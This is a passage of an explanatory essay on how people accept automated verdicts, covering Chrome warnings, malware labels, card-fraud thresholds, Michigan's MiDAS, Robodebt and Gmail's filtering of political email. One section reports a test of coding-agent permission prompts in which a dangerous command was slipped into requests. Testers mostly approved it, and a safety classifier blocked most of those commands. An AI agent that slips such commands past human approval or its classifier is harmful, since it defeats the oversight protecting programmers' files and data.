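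Chrome's download warnings now show how sure Google is that a file is dangerous. 9to5Google's *Google on how Chrome's new downloads tray UI is better for security* (2024) describes a grey triangle for "suspicious" files, where Google is less sure, and a red stop sign for "dangerous" ones. Google says that people bypass fewer warnings as a result. *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025), an experiment with 750 people, found that phishing warnings with explanations written by language models protected people about as well as ones that experts had written.

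### Why false alarms have to be rare

The 99% accurate email filter flagged as many honest messages as phishing ones, even though one message in a hundred was phishing. Dangerous web pages are much rarer than that, so false alarms matter even more. Imagine that people open a million pages, of which 100 are malicious, and that the browser catches 95 of those. Everything then depends on how it treats the 999,900 safe pages:

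| | One false alarm per 100,000 safe pages | One false alarm per 1,000 safe pages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| Share of warnings that are right | about 90% | about 9% |

Users of the browser in the right-hand column would soon learn that its warnings are usually wrong and would be sensible to doubt them.

If warnings were usually wrong, people would doubt the correct ones as well. Borrowing very roughly from Chrome in 2013, suppose people click through 20% of warnings from a browser that is usually right and 70% from one that is usually wrong. With one visitor to each malicious page, 76 of the 95 people warned by the first browser turn back, compared with about 28 for the second. Even if the second browser caught all 100 malicious pages, only 30 people would turn back, so a stricter browser can catch more threats but protect fewer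 people.

Google is now taking some risk of this kind. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission by default before opening an unencrypted site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). An attacker could tamper with such a connection, but this won't happen on most visits. If Chrome warned people every time, they might stop reading its warnings altogether.

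Chrome therefore doesn't keep warning people about insecure sites they visit regularly, and by default it doesn't warn them about private sites, such as a home router's settings page. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. That is encouraging, although the figures don't show whether people became any less careful with malware warnings.

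### Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes

Security companies also flag software that is harder to judge than a fake bank page. They often use the label "potentially unwanted program" (PUP) for software such as a browser toolbar that comes with another download, or a "cleaner" that exaggerates a computer's problems to sell a fix. Such a program may do what its maker promises, and some people install it on purpose, so whether it is unwanted depends partly on who owns the computer.

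In 2016 Malwarebytes, which makes security software, began flagging two programs from a competitor, Enigma Software, as "malicious", "threats" and potentially unwanted programs. Its software quarantined them, and people who used both companies' products deleted Enigma's. The alleged reason was that the programs were scareware, which frightens people into paying for protection. Enigma had sued a review website affiliated with Malwarebytes earlier that year. It saw the labels as retaliation for that lawsuit and sued Malwarebytes too.

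The courts first had to decide whether Enigma could sue over a filtering decision. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies that provide tools for blocking objectionable material, and a federal district court in California dismissed the case on that ground. According to IP Update's *False Advertising*, the Ninth Circuit appeals court reversed the dismissal, holding that the protection doesn't cover blocking driven by "anticompetitive animus". The Supreme Court declined to review the case.

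The district court then dismissed it again, this time because it considered the labels opinions, which can't be false advertising. In June 2023 the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that decision too, by two votes to one. According to Tushnet (2023), in *The fact/opinion divide*, the majority held that a security company makes a factual claim, which evidence could disprove, when it calls a competitor's program "malicious" or a "threat", but expresses an opinion when it calls the program "potentially unwanted". The dissenting judge, whom Torpey and Annette quote in *Potential Lanham Act Reverberations*, feared a "chilling message to cybersecurity companies".

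That fear has some basis. "Malicious" tells a user more than "potentially unwanted", but it now carries more legal risk, so a cautious company has a reason to choose the vaguer label. In *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, the law professor Eric Goldman harshly criticizes the rulings, though he had helped file a brief supporting Malwarebytes' request for Supreme Court review. But if courts treated every security label as an opinion, a company could call its rival's product a threat without defending the claim, and few customers could check it. The ruling also concerns what companies say about competitors, so it poses much less legal risk to a browser maker that flags a fake bank site.

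Malwarebytes next argued that its labels weren't advertising. Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*, reports that in June 2024 the district court refused to dismiss Enigma's claims. Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, says a green "upgrade now" button in Malwarebytes' program played a key role in the court's analysis, presumably because it made the screen look like a sales pitch. The ruling came nearly eight years after Malwarebytes applied the labels, and no court had yet decided whether Enigma's programs were a threat.

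The people who deleted Enigma's programs had accepted the verdict, but Enigma objected. Click-through rates can't measure such objections because they cover only the people a warning is supposed to protect. If Safe Browsing lists an honest shop by mistake, the shop loses the customers who heed the warning.

### Permission requests in coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Because some commands can delete files or send private data elsewhere, many agents ask for permission first. These requests resemble browser warnings, except that a programmer may get dozens or hundreds a day, nearly all for harmless commands.

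People respond much as the false-alarm example suggests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those approvals are probably correct. To test what happens when one isn't, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work, and at some point replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

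Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, so programmers protecting their own files might be more careful, though they would have to be far more careful to match the classifier. A bigger limitation is that the comparison used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, warned that it would sometimes block harmless commands.

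Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans have started in this "auto mode" by default. The programmer no longer approves each action. The classifier allows actions it judges safe and blocks those it judges risky. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks her. After repeated blocks, she goes back to approving actions herself. She can also switch auto mode off, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automatic review mode.

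Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

Before the default changed, a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code began with permission checks switched off. For the programmers who did this, the realistic alternative to the classifier was no check at all. Chrome's engineers feared that people would likewise switch off Safe Browsing if it never let them past a warning.

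The same users are much less accepting when Claude Code shows them a plan for the work ahead, rejecting 39% of plans. A rejection may only mean that the programmer wants something changed, but she has to read the plan to know that. She is also the best judge of what she wants built, whereas spotting one dangerous command among a hundred routine ones takes patience that few people have late in the day.

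## Fraud detection by banks and benefit agencies

Americans told Pew they were as willing to let AI search for fraud in benefit claims as for financial crime. But a bank that stops an unusual card payment usually suspects that a thief has the card and asks the customer for help, while an agency that flags a benefit claim suspects the claimant.

### How a bank stops a card payment

Suppose a woman who mostly buys groceries and train tickets tries to pay £900 for a camera at 3 a.m., from a shop abroad. The bank's check works roughly like this:

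1. Software compares the payment with her card's history, including her usual amounts, hours and countries.
2. A model turns the comparison into a risk score, which the bank combines with rules written by its experts.
3. If the result crosses a threshold, the bank declines the payment or sends it to a human analyst.
4. The bank asks her whether she made the payment. If she did, she confirms it and, as Santander's *Declined Payment* tells customers, will probably have to pay again.

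Because fraud is rare, fraud detection systems produce many false alarms. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) studied about 900 million card transactions from the Spanish bank BBVA, of which roughly one in 7,400 was fraudulent. They cite industry estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud was fraudulent, and that one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the previous year. Their own model produced 54% fewer false positives than BBVA's existing system. These figures are old, and banks' models have presumably improved since.

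Where to put the threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. *SecureBank* (2025) chooses it by minimising

cost = 1 × (false positives) + 50 × (false negatives)

In the experiment's validation data, the best threshold caught 85 frauds, missed 13 and stopped 34 honest payments. A missed fraud counted 50 times as much as a stopped honest payment, giving a weighted total of 34 + 13 × 50 = 684. These weights are an assumption made for the experiment. Under them, stopping a payment with probability p of being fraudulent is worthwhile when 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 2%. A bank using these weights would therefore stop a payment that was 97% likely to be honest.

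That is reasonable only if a wrong decline does little harm. If a false positive did 50 times as much harm as a missed fraud, the same calculation would require 98% certainty.

For card payments, the harm is usually small. A missed fraud can empty the customer's account or leave the shop with the loss, depending on how soon she notices and on her bank's rules for reversing payments, according to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020). A wrong decline takes up some of her time and embarrasses her, and the shop may lose a sale. She can often undo it herself within minutes, but not always. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5101763*, a Santander customer complained that a payment failed again after he had confirmed it by text, and still failed after staff told him on the phone that it had cleared.

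### What customers do after a wrong decline

Customers mind having payments declined. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) reports that people who have had more than three declines on a card are 2.5 times less likely to use it again. Riskified's *How Consumers Respond To False Declines* describes a survey by the research firm Javelin in which 66% of cardholders who were declined online later bought less from the shop or stopped buying there. Aite Group's *Combating False Declines Through Customer Engagement* (2017), based on 1,095 US consumers, found that people with higher incomes were more inclined to leave their bank over a false decline.

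All of this evidence comes from the payments industry and its consultants. Riskified, for example, sells fraud screening to shops and gains if they worry about wrong declines. Leaving a bank also doesn't amount to rejecting fraud checks, since a customer who switches to another bank's card still faces much the same checks. In Gibson's terms, her specific support for the first bank's decisions has fallen, but her diffuse support for banks checking payments may be intact.

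### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 financial crisis, and that the state's auditor had found it may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency also hoped to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff, according to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. One contractor said automation was also meant to reverse a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too punitive.

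That phrase appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), which describes the system in detail. Fraud under Michigan law requires an intentional misrepresentation or omission. MiDAS looked for it as follows:

1. It compared the wages that employers reported for each quarter with the benefits people had received.
2. If an employer hadn't broken the wages down by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks.
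3. If someone seemed to have earned wages while on benefits, MiDAS flagged the case and sent a questionnaire.
4. If she didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, MiDAS concluded that she had intentionally deceived the agency.
5. If she did reply, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same conclusion, even when she denied any intention to mislead. One of them was "I needed the money".
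6. MiDAS then demanded repayment, a penalty of two to four times that amount, and interest of 1% a month. If she didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, the state could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

The second step could make an honest person look guilty. A man might earn $2,600 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lose his job, and claim benefits for the other nine. Spread evenly over the quarter, his wages come to $200 a week, so he appears to have hidden nine weeks of earnings, even though he and his employer reported everything correctly.

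An unanswered message is very poor evidence of intent to defraud, and many people didn't see the questionnaire. MiDAS posted it to an online account and sent an email that didn't mention fraud, or mailed it to an old address, and it kept using addresses after letters had been returned. It also searched claims up to six years old, and those claimants had little reason to keep checking for messages. The agency charged one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380 after she failed to respond. She may have had a chance to see the questionnaire, since the court noted that someone had opened her online account 22 times while it was there. The agency reversed the finding in 2017, after she had filed for bankruptcy.

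MiDAS followed if-then rules that a clerk could have applied with a calculator, so it did not need machine learning. It could not work out what anyone intended.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold. According to Charette, the money the agency held from fraud findings and fines grew from around $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year.

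Accounts of MiDAS often give its error rate as 93%. That figure comes from the agency's first review, in which it overturned 93% of 22,427 cases, as FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported. The Associated Press (2017) specified that these were cases the computer had decided alone. The final results appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

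| Who decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 reversals in total, or 70% of the cases reviewed. The agency said that in most of them the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. Its earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covered cases with some staff involvement and attributed 72% of reversals to averaged wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The reversal rate is still the relevant measure for fraud accusations, because it shows how often the agency couldn't support them.

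The investigators' record is nearly as troubling as that of the computer system, MiDAS. Staff could apply the same decision rules, and where a rule was bad, they would reach the same bad result.

Oddly, MiDAS was not much less accurate than the card-fraud systems of its day. About 15% of its computer-only findings survived review, compared with the estimate that one in five flagged card payments was fraudulent. What made it so much worse was what happened next:

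| | Declined card payment | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Usual suspect | A stranger with the card details | The claimant |
| If nobody replies | The payment doesn't go through | The agency finds fraud |
| Cost of a false positive | Delay, embarrassment, perhaps a lost purchase | Repayment plus a penalty of up to four times as much |
| Time to put right | Usually minutes | Often years |

### Appeals and the settlement

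Some claimants lost their homes or went bankrupt, and Carr reports that many kept failing credit checks. In April 2015 a group of claimants sued, and that August the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases. In 2017 the agency agreed to the review and began refunding $20.8 million.

In October 2022 the State of Michigan (2022) announced that it would pay $20 million to settle a separate lawsuit seeking compensation for the harm. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reported that about 3,200 people were sharing the money, an average of about $6,250 each before any legal fees. Others got nothing because eligibility depended on when the state had first taken their money (Michigan Public, 2022).

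The federal courts gave claimants less relief. The judge in *Cahoo* found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures fell short of basic due process, but he refused to let some 67,000 people sue as a group because their experiences differed too much. In 2023 an appeals court ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors because the claimants hadn't shown a violation of clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

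The number of appeals is a poor measure of how many people accepted MiDAS's fraud findings. The agency counted 4,955 cases resolved through appeals and 62,784 in which nobody had appealed, so only about 7% went to appeal. But many people didn't know about the findings until the appeal deadline had passed, and the agency later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had challenged.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

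Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, also relied on averaging. The government divided people's annual income evenly into fortnights, compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits, and told them to disprove any debt this produced. Like MiDAS, it used a simple rule rather than AI, but it mostly accused people of owing money, not of fraud. SBS reports that hundreds of thousands of people were wrongly accused. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Group members had received roughly A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

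From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model, trained on past cases, to score applications for childcare benefits. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials received high scores with no explanation of them. But the model only helped choose whom to investigate. Other accusations began with ordinary investigations of childminding agencies, and officials themselves applied the law very strictly, demanding a whole year's benefits back over small paperwork errors. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

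### A machine that calls someone a liar

The people who work with such systems have to decide whether to believe them. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested how members of the public respond when an AI accuses someone of lying. Each of the 373 participants read ten short accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident. Some accounts were true and some were false, and each came with a reason the writer might have lied, such as getting more money from an insurer. A slider showed an AI lie detector's verdict on a scale from −50 (a lie) to 50 (true), with more confident verdicts nearer the ends. Participants then gave their own answer on the same scale.

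The detector was fictitious. Its verdicts were correct 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other, and participants were told which version they had. The researchers expected people to follow the accurate detector more closely when it was confident.

Participants' answers differed from the detector's verdicts, especially when it called an account a lie. In those cases, their answers were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end of the scale than the verdict, compared with about 5 points closer to the lying end when it called an account true. The more confident a lie verdict was, the further participants moved away from it.

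Part of this could come from the scale, because someone who stays near the middle is automatically further from a verdict of −45 than from one of −5. But that should apply equally to confident verdicts of truth, where the size of the disagreement didn't change significantly with confidence.

The doubts made people less accurate. Loconte and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen true account would score as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing would score 0.5. The better detector scored 0.90 on its own, but people who had seen its verdicts scored 0.76. With the poor detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector scored 0.54, a difference that was not significant.

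Participants who thought they could outperform the AI deviated more from its verdicts (a correlation of 0.34), although in earlier research people did no better than chance at spotting lies. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation has harmful social consequences. Nobody in the experiment earned anything for being right, and the writers faced no consequences, so real investigators might behave differently.

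Michigan's staff had shown the same hesitation, and the contractor treated it as a fault that software could correct. Overruling the better detector was usually a mistake in the experiment, but it would have been wise to overrule a system whose accusations held up 15% of the time.

### Protected or accused

These participants were judging strangers. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) comes closer to testing whether acceptance depends on who bears the risk. The researchers asked people in the US and UK who should decide welfare claims, on a scale from 0 (a public servant) to 100 (an AI program), when the AI was faster but wrongly rejected more claims. Claimants were less willing to choose AI than non-claimants were, by 5.9 points in the US and 5.7 in the UK.

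People who didn't claim benefits also overestimated how willing claimants would be, by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, where they could earn money for guessing correctly. A government that relied on a general poll would therefore overestimate acceptance among the people its system judges.

Still, a gap of six points out of 100 is far too small to explain the difference between a mildly annoyed cardholder and a claimant who sues the state. The survey covered ordinary benefits decisions, and knowing you might one day be rejected is much milder than having the state call you a fraud. More surprisingly, telling UK participants that they could ask for redress after an unfair rejection made no significant difference, perhaps because a chance to appeal is little comfort to people who need the money this month.

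The usual claim that people accept automated fraud verdicts therefore holds best for card payments, and even there the evidence is limited. People accept a verdict more readily when the system is protecting them, but also when they can correct a mistake quickly. A customer whose bank declines her card is briefly under suspicion too, but she can clear herself by replying to a text. If MiDAS had requested payslips and taken no money until a person had read them, many of the same false positives would have taken claimants an afternoon to resolve. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary both whom the system suspects and how easily that person can reverse the verdict.

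### Account closures

A bank may also suspect its own customer of laundering money. It may then freeze or close her account, and British and American law can forbid it to tell her that it has reported her, because a warning would let a real criminal hide the money. An innocent customer may get only a letter closing her account, and if she is politically active, she may well conclude that her politics were the reason.

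Politics sometimes plays a part in account closures. In 2023 it emerged that Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest, was closing the accounts of Nigel Farage, the British politician who had campaigned for Brexit. Internal documents he obtained discussed his public views as well as his value as a customer. A law firm hired by NatWest later found the decision lawful and mainly commercial, though the bank had also considered his public statements. People made that decision, so it isn't evidence about automated verdicts, but it gave other customers a reason to distrust unexplained closures. When the UK's Financial Conduct Authority questioned 34 banks and payment firms that year, none reported closing an account primarily over a customer's political views. The firms were reporting on themselves, so this is only mildly reassuring. In the US, President Trump signed an order in August 2025 against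 what it called "politicized or unlawful debanking".

Automation could make these disputes harder to settle. Anti-money-laundering software might flag a campaign group, whatever it stands for, because hundreds of strangers send it small sums, some from abroad. If the software flagged more groups on one side, their supporters would see bias, and the bank might be unable to show them the payments that triggered the alerts. A regulator could check for bias by comparing closure rates for similar accounts across the political spectrum, but it would first need to know the customers' politics, which few people would want their bank to record.

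## Gmail's spam filter and political fundraising email

Email gives a cleaner test of whether politics changes what people accept, because the same software sorts shoe advertisements and appeals from candidates. The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google over emails that kept landing in Gmail's spam folder, whereas a shoe shop with the same problem might hire a consultant.

### How a message ends up as spam

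A spam verdict depends largely on what the recipient wants, unlike a phishing verdict. In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers have usually defined spam as unsolicited email, whereas Google counts anything the user doesn't want. By Google's definition, a party's fundraising email can be spam even if the recipient signed up for it two years ago.

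Google doesn't publish how its spam filter weights different signals, but email specialists know much of what goes into it. The most obvious signal is the spam rate, which Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, a help page for senders, defines as the percentage of messages that recipients manually mark as spam. Since February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required everyone who sends email to personal Gmail accounts to keep that rate below 0.3%. Senders also have to authenticate their mail, which shows who sent it but not whether anyone wanted it. They can use SPF, a public list of the servers that may send for a domain, or DKIM, a cryptographic signature on each message.

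Other signals come from the sender's habits. Anti-spam companies keep spamtraps, email addresses that no real person uses. A campaign that writes to one has probably bought or scraped its list, or failed to clean it. Blocklist companies use spamtrap hits to decide which domains and servers to list, and email providers may then filter anything connected with those domains and servers. Gamba and colleagues describe how some early blocklists listed whole ranges of IP addresses, which blocked entire regions or providers along with the abusers. Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo later grew large enough to train far better filters of their own, and senders everywhere had to meet their standards.

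Even without information about a sender's party, the software could treat the parties differently if one of them bought more old mailing lists, or if the people on its lists pressed the spam button more readily.

### An experiment with 102 inboxes

Iqbal and colleagues, computer scientists at North Carolina State University, measured the difference during the 2020 election. They created 102 email accounts, 34 each at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for messages from Joe Biden, Donald Trump, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. Between July and November the accounts received 318,108 emails. The researchers did not interact with the emails in 66 of the accounts, so that their actions could not influence the filters.

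In these untouched accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones to spam. Outlook sent most emails from both parties to spam, including 95.8% of Democratic emails and 75.4% of Republican ones. Yahoo also filtered a larger share of Democratic emails, by about 14 percentage points. The age, gender and ethnicity that the researchers invented for the account holders made no difference.

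Republican emails might simply have looked more like spam, with more capital letters or links. To allow for this, the researchers used propensity score matching. For Gmail it worked like this:

1. A statistical model estimated, from an email's features, the probability that a Republican had sent it.
2. The researchers paired each Republican email with a Democratic one that had nearly the same probability, and dropped those without a partner.
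3. They compared how often Gmail had sent each side's emails to spam.

They did this once with features such as length, capital letters and images, and six more times with words typical of particular subjects, such as fundraising. Gmail's gap narrowed for some subjects but stayed above 40 points.

Iqbal and colleagues concluded that a sender's political affiliation appeared to play some role. The matching is weak support for that, because it left out the sender's reputation. The researchers knew only which server had sent each email, and they didn't match on the server because most campaigns used big marketing firms that a filter was unlikely to penalise. But a campaign's own domain also builds up a reputation. Of two emails with similar wording, one could come from a campaign that writes only to its subscribers and the other from a campaign that also writes to a list it bought. The researchers'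 accounts had all signed up, but a domain's reputation depends on the email it sends to everyone.

The other 36 accounts tested what happens when the owner expresses a view. Reading every email changed almost nothing. Moving messages between folders changed a great deal in Gmail:

| What the owner did | Democratic emails in spam | Republican emails in spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
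| Repeatedly moved everything in the inbox to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Repeatedly moved everything in spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

Only four Gmail accounts received each treatment, but the changes are large. Someone who wants Republican emails can train Gmail to deliver them by correcting its filter. The same corrections had little effect on Outlook. Users also have to look in the spam folder to make these corrections, which most people seldom do, whereas a bank that stops a payment tells the customer.

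Iqbal and colleagues had "no reason to believe" that the companies had set out to influence voters. They thought the filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam. According to a news report quoted by the Election Law Blog, Google complained that the sample was small and old, and that the study did not account for which campaigns had used the tools Google recommends to bulk senders. The sample was not small, at more than 300,000 emails, but the objection about tools is serious because the study's matching did not account for their use.

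Volume may explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Gmail filtered a larger share of each party's emails in weeks when that party sent more (correlations of about 0.45). But in a later test, the review site EmailTooltester found 40% of Trump's emails in spam folders and 5.2% of Biden's, although Biden had sent nearly 47 times as many.

### From the election commission to the Ninth Circuit

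In April 2022 the RNC and the party's Senate and House campaign committees complained to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, that Gmail's filtering could amount to a corporate contribution to Democrats. They wrote that the North Carolina study answered the question of overall bias with a "resounding" yes. The percentages show a gap but not its cause. The commission dismissed the complaint, and in January 2023 a Google spokesman described the decision to The Verge as bipartisan.

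The Republican National Committee sued Google in October 2022, alleging that it had sent the committee's end-of-month appeals to spam for ten months in a row (Fortune, 2022). Google denied filtering by political affiliation. Campaigns tend to send the most email just before fundraising deadlines, so a filter that reacts to volume and complaints could produce the same pattern without a partisan rule.

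Judge Daniel Calabretta called the RNC's claims "pure speculation", as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails*, a reprint from the New York Times. The RNC came back with more detail. It said the problem had stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more email. It had also aimed its messages at people who had recently engaged with them, and Google's own data put its spam rate within the recommended limits. The court dismissed the case again, and on 16 January 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, sets out its reasons:

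- The rules for common carriers, such as railways, which must serve all comers, are a poor fit for email.
- The RNC hadn't shown a special relationship with Google, a specific economic loss, or that Google had caused one. A legal duty of care towards senders might also discourage useful filtering.
- The RNC couldn't sue under California's civil rights law because it had never used Gmail or tried to.
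- There was nothing for an injunction to stop, since the RNC itself said the problem had ended in October 2022.

The appeals court therefore didn't need to decide whether the filter was biased. Goldman thinks the evidence for partisan bias was never credible, and says the researchers criticised the RNC's reading of their study. Like Enigma, the RNC objected to a filter that other people had chosen to use. Gmail users might have a better claim to sue, but they seldom know which emails they missed.

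The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, focused his complaint on those users. In a letter dated 28 August 2025 (FTC, 2025), Andrew Ferguson told the chief executive of Google's parent company that partisan filtering might break the law in two ways. It could be deceptive if it misled reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, and unfair if it caused them substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. He wrote that people expect to hear from the candidates they have chosen, and that Gmail could face an investigation if it prevented this.

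Ferguson offered no measurements of his own and cited no survey of Gmail users. He relied on a New York Post story, a comment from the party's two congressional campaign committees, and the RNC's lawsuit. The dispute is good evidence that Republican politicians and fundraisers reject the filter's decisions, but it shows very little about what the emails' recipients think.

### WinRed and the spamtraps

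The Post's story concerned WinRed, the main platform for donations to Republicans. ActBlue does the same job for Democrats. Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, had sent pairs of emails that were identical except for the donation link. According to Townhall, a conservative site, the WinRed version went to spam with a warning, while the ActBlue version reached the inbox. If that account is accurate, the test is better evidence than the matching in 2020, because only the link varied. It would show that Gmail penalised the link, but not why.

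Krebs on Security (2025) reports a rival explanation from people who track spam. Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that runs spamtraps, said WinRed's emails hit its traps far more often than ActBlue's. It reported a nearly fourfold disparity or increase (the wording allows either) in the last week of July 2025. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who heads the blocklist SURBL, said his traps showed the same pattern and that the content of the emails was irrelevant. The conservative commentator Erickson likewise blames Republican consultants for managing their lists badly. His view is somewhat more credible because he also says he wouldn't be surprised if Google employees were trying to hurt Republicans.

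Krebs gives no figure for spamtrap hits per message, so part of the difference could come from WinRed's customers sending more email. SURBL was also defending its own blocklist. Still, two companies with separate traps saw the same pattern, and bad mailing lists would explain the filtering without any political motive.

They wouldn't make the result fair to every campaign. Many candidates link to the same WinRed domain in their emails, so a few with bad mailing lists can damage its reputation for all of them. Emails from a candidate who writes only to willing subscribers then go to spam too. Honest senders had a similar problem when early blocklists listed whole ranges of addresses.

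Gmail also put a red banner on some of the emails, warning that they seemed dangerous. Spamtrap hits are evidence that people didn't ask for an email, but not that its donation page will steal their card details. In Enigma's case, the Ninth Circuit had similarly distinguished "threat" from "potentially unwanted".

*Google scraps Gmail 'blacklist' that labeled GOP fundraiser emails 'dangerous'* (Barrabi, 2025) reported on 15 September that Google had stopped using the blocklist behind the warnings. Complaints continued, and in March Townhall (2026) published an example of Gmail warning that a WinRed link led to a site that had previously hosted phishing pages. Townhall also described a study of more than 12,000 emails over 90 days by Inbox.GOP, a Republican source, in which 64% of Democratic emails reached the inbox, compared with 46% of Republican ones. That 18-point gap is much smaller than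 Gmail's 59-point gap in 2020, but a difference in method could account for the change.

Senders have a kind of appeal. Bulk senders who follow Google's guidelines and attract few spam reports can use its *Sender Contact Form* to ask for a review, which Google conducts against fixed thresholds. In Tyler's terms, this process is neutral but gives senders little voice. SURBL also took questions. Dijkxhoorn says that when WinRed asked about its listing, he suggested likely causes, and WinRed replied only that he was interfering with US elections. WinRed didn't comment to Krebs, so this is only Dijkxhoorn's account.

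Other critics' objections don't depend on the filter being wrong. Buzzetti argues in *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations* that even if the filtering was justified, a few companies hold unaccountable power over political communication. Counting spamtrap hits can't answer this objection because it concerns the filter's normative legitimacy.

### The estimate of $117 million

The 142,000 donations in Buzzetti's title come from a study that two university researchers, Cameron Ellis (Iowa) and Lars Powell (Alabama), published on 7 July 2026. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, describes their method. They identified two periods in 2025 when emails with WinRed links were going to spam, and compared first-time donations through WinRed with normal levels:

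| Period in 2025 | Email services | Fall in first-time donations |
|---|---|---|
| February to April | Outlook | 83% |
| 30 June to 15 September | Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo | 75% |

Altogether they counted 142,126 missing donations, which they valued at $117 million using Federal Election Commission data. Buzzetti's title is unfair to Gmail because the total includes donations missing at Outlook and Yahoo, and Gmail had no part in the first period.

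The estimate works out to about $823 per missing donation, which is surprisingly large for a first gift in response to an email. Ellis and Powell may have included what new donors would have given over the following months or years. If so, much of the $117 million is a forecast of donations that campaigns hadn't yet had the chance to ask for.

The total also depends on what counts as a normal level of donations, because giving rises and falls with the news and the electoral calendar. Even an accurate total wouldn't show that the filters were wrong. Campaigns find new donors partly by writing to people who have never heard from them, and spam filters are supposed to discourage that, so a filter that stopped only unsolicited appeals would still cost campaigns money.

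The loss could still be very large. The RNC and the party's two congressional committees together raised $377 million in 2025, and the estimate equals nearly a third of that, although much of the missing money would have gone to other Republican campaigns.

### The Verified Sender Program

In September 2022, Google began a pilot that exempted participating political committees' email from ordinary spam detection. Gmail instead asked recipients whether they wanted to keep receiving the messages. Google told the FEC that it would still filter for phishing, malware and illegal content. More than 100 committees took part, but according to Google, the RNC hadn't signed up when it sued the company. The pilot ended in January 2023, as Google had scheduled.

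The Gmail Verified Sender Program opened on 8 September 2026, two months before the midterm elections. CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* (2026) gives the conditions in detail:

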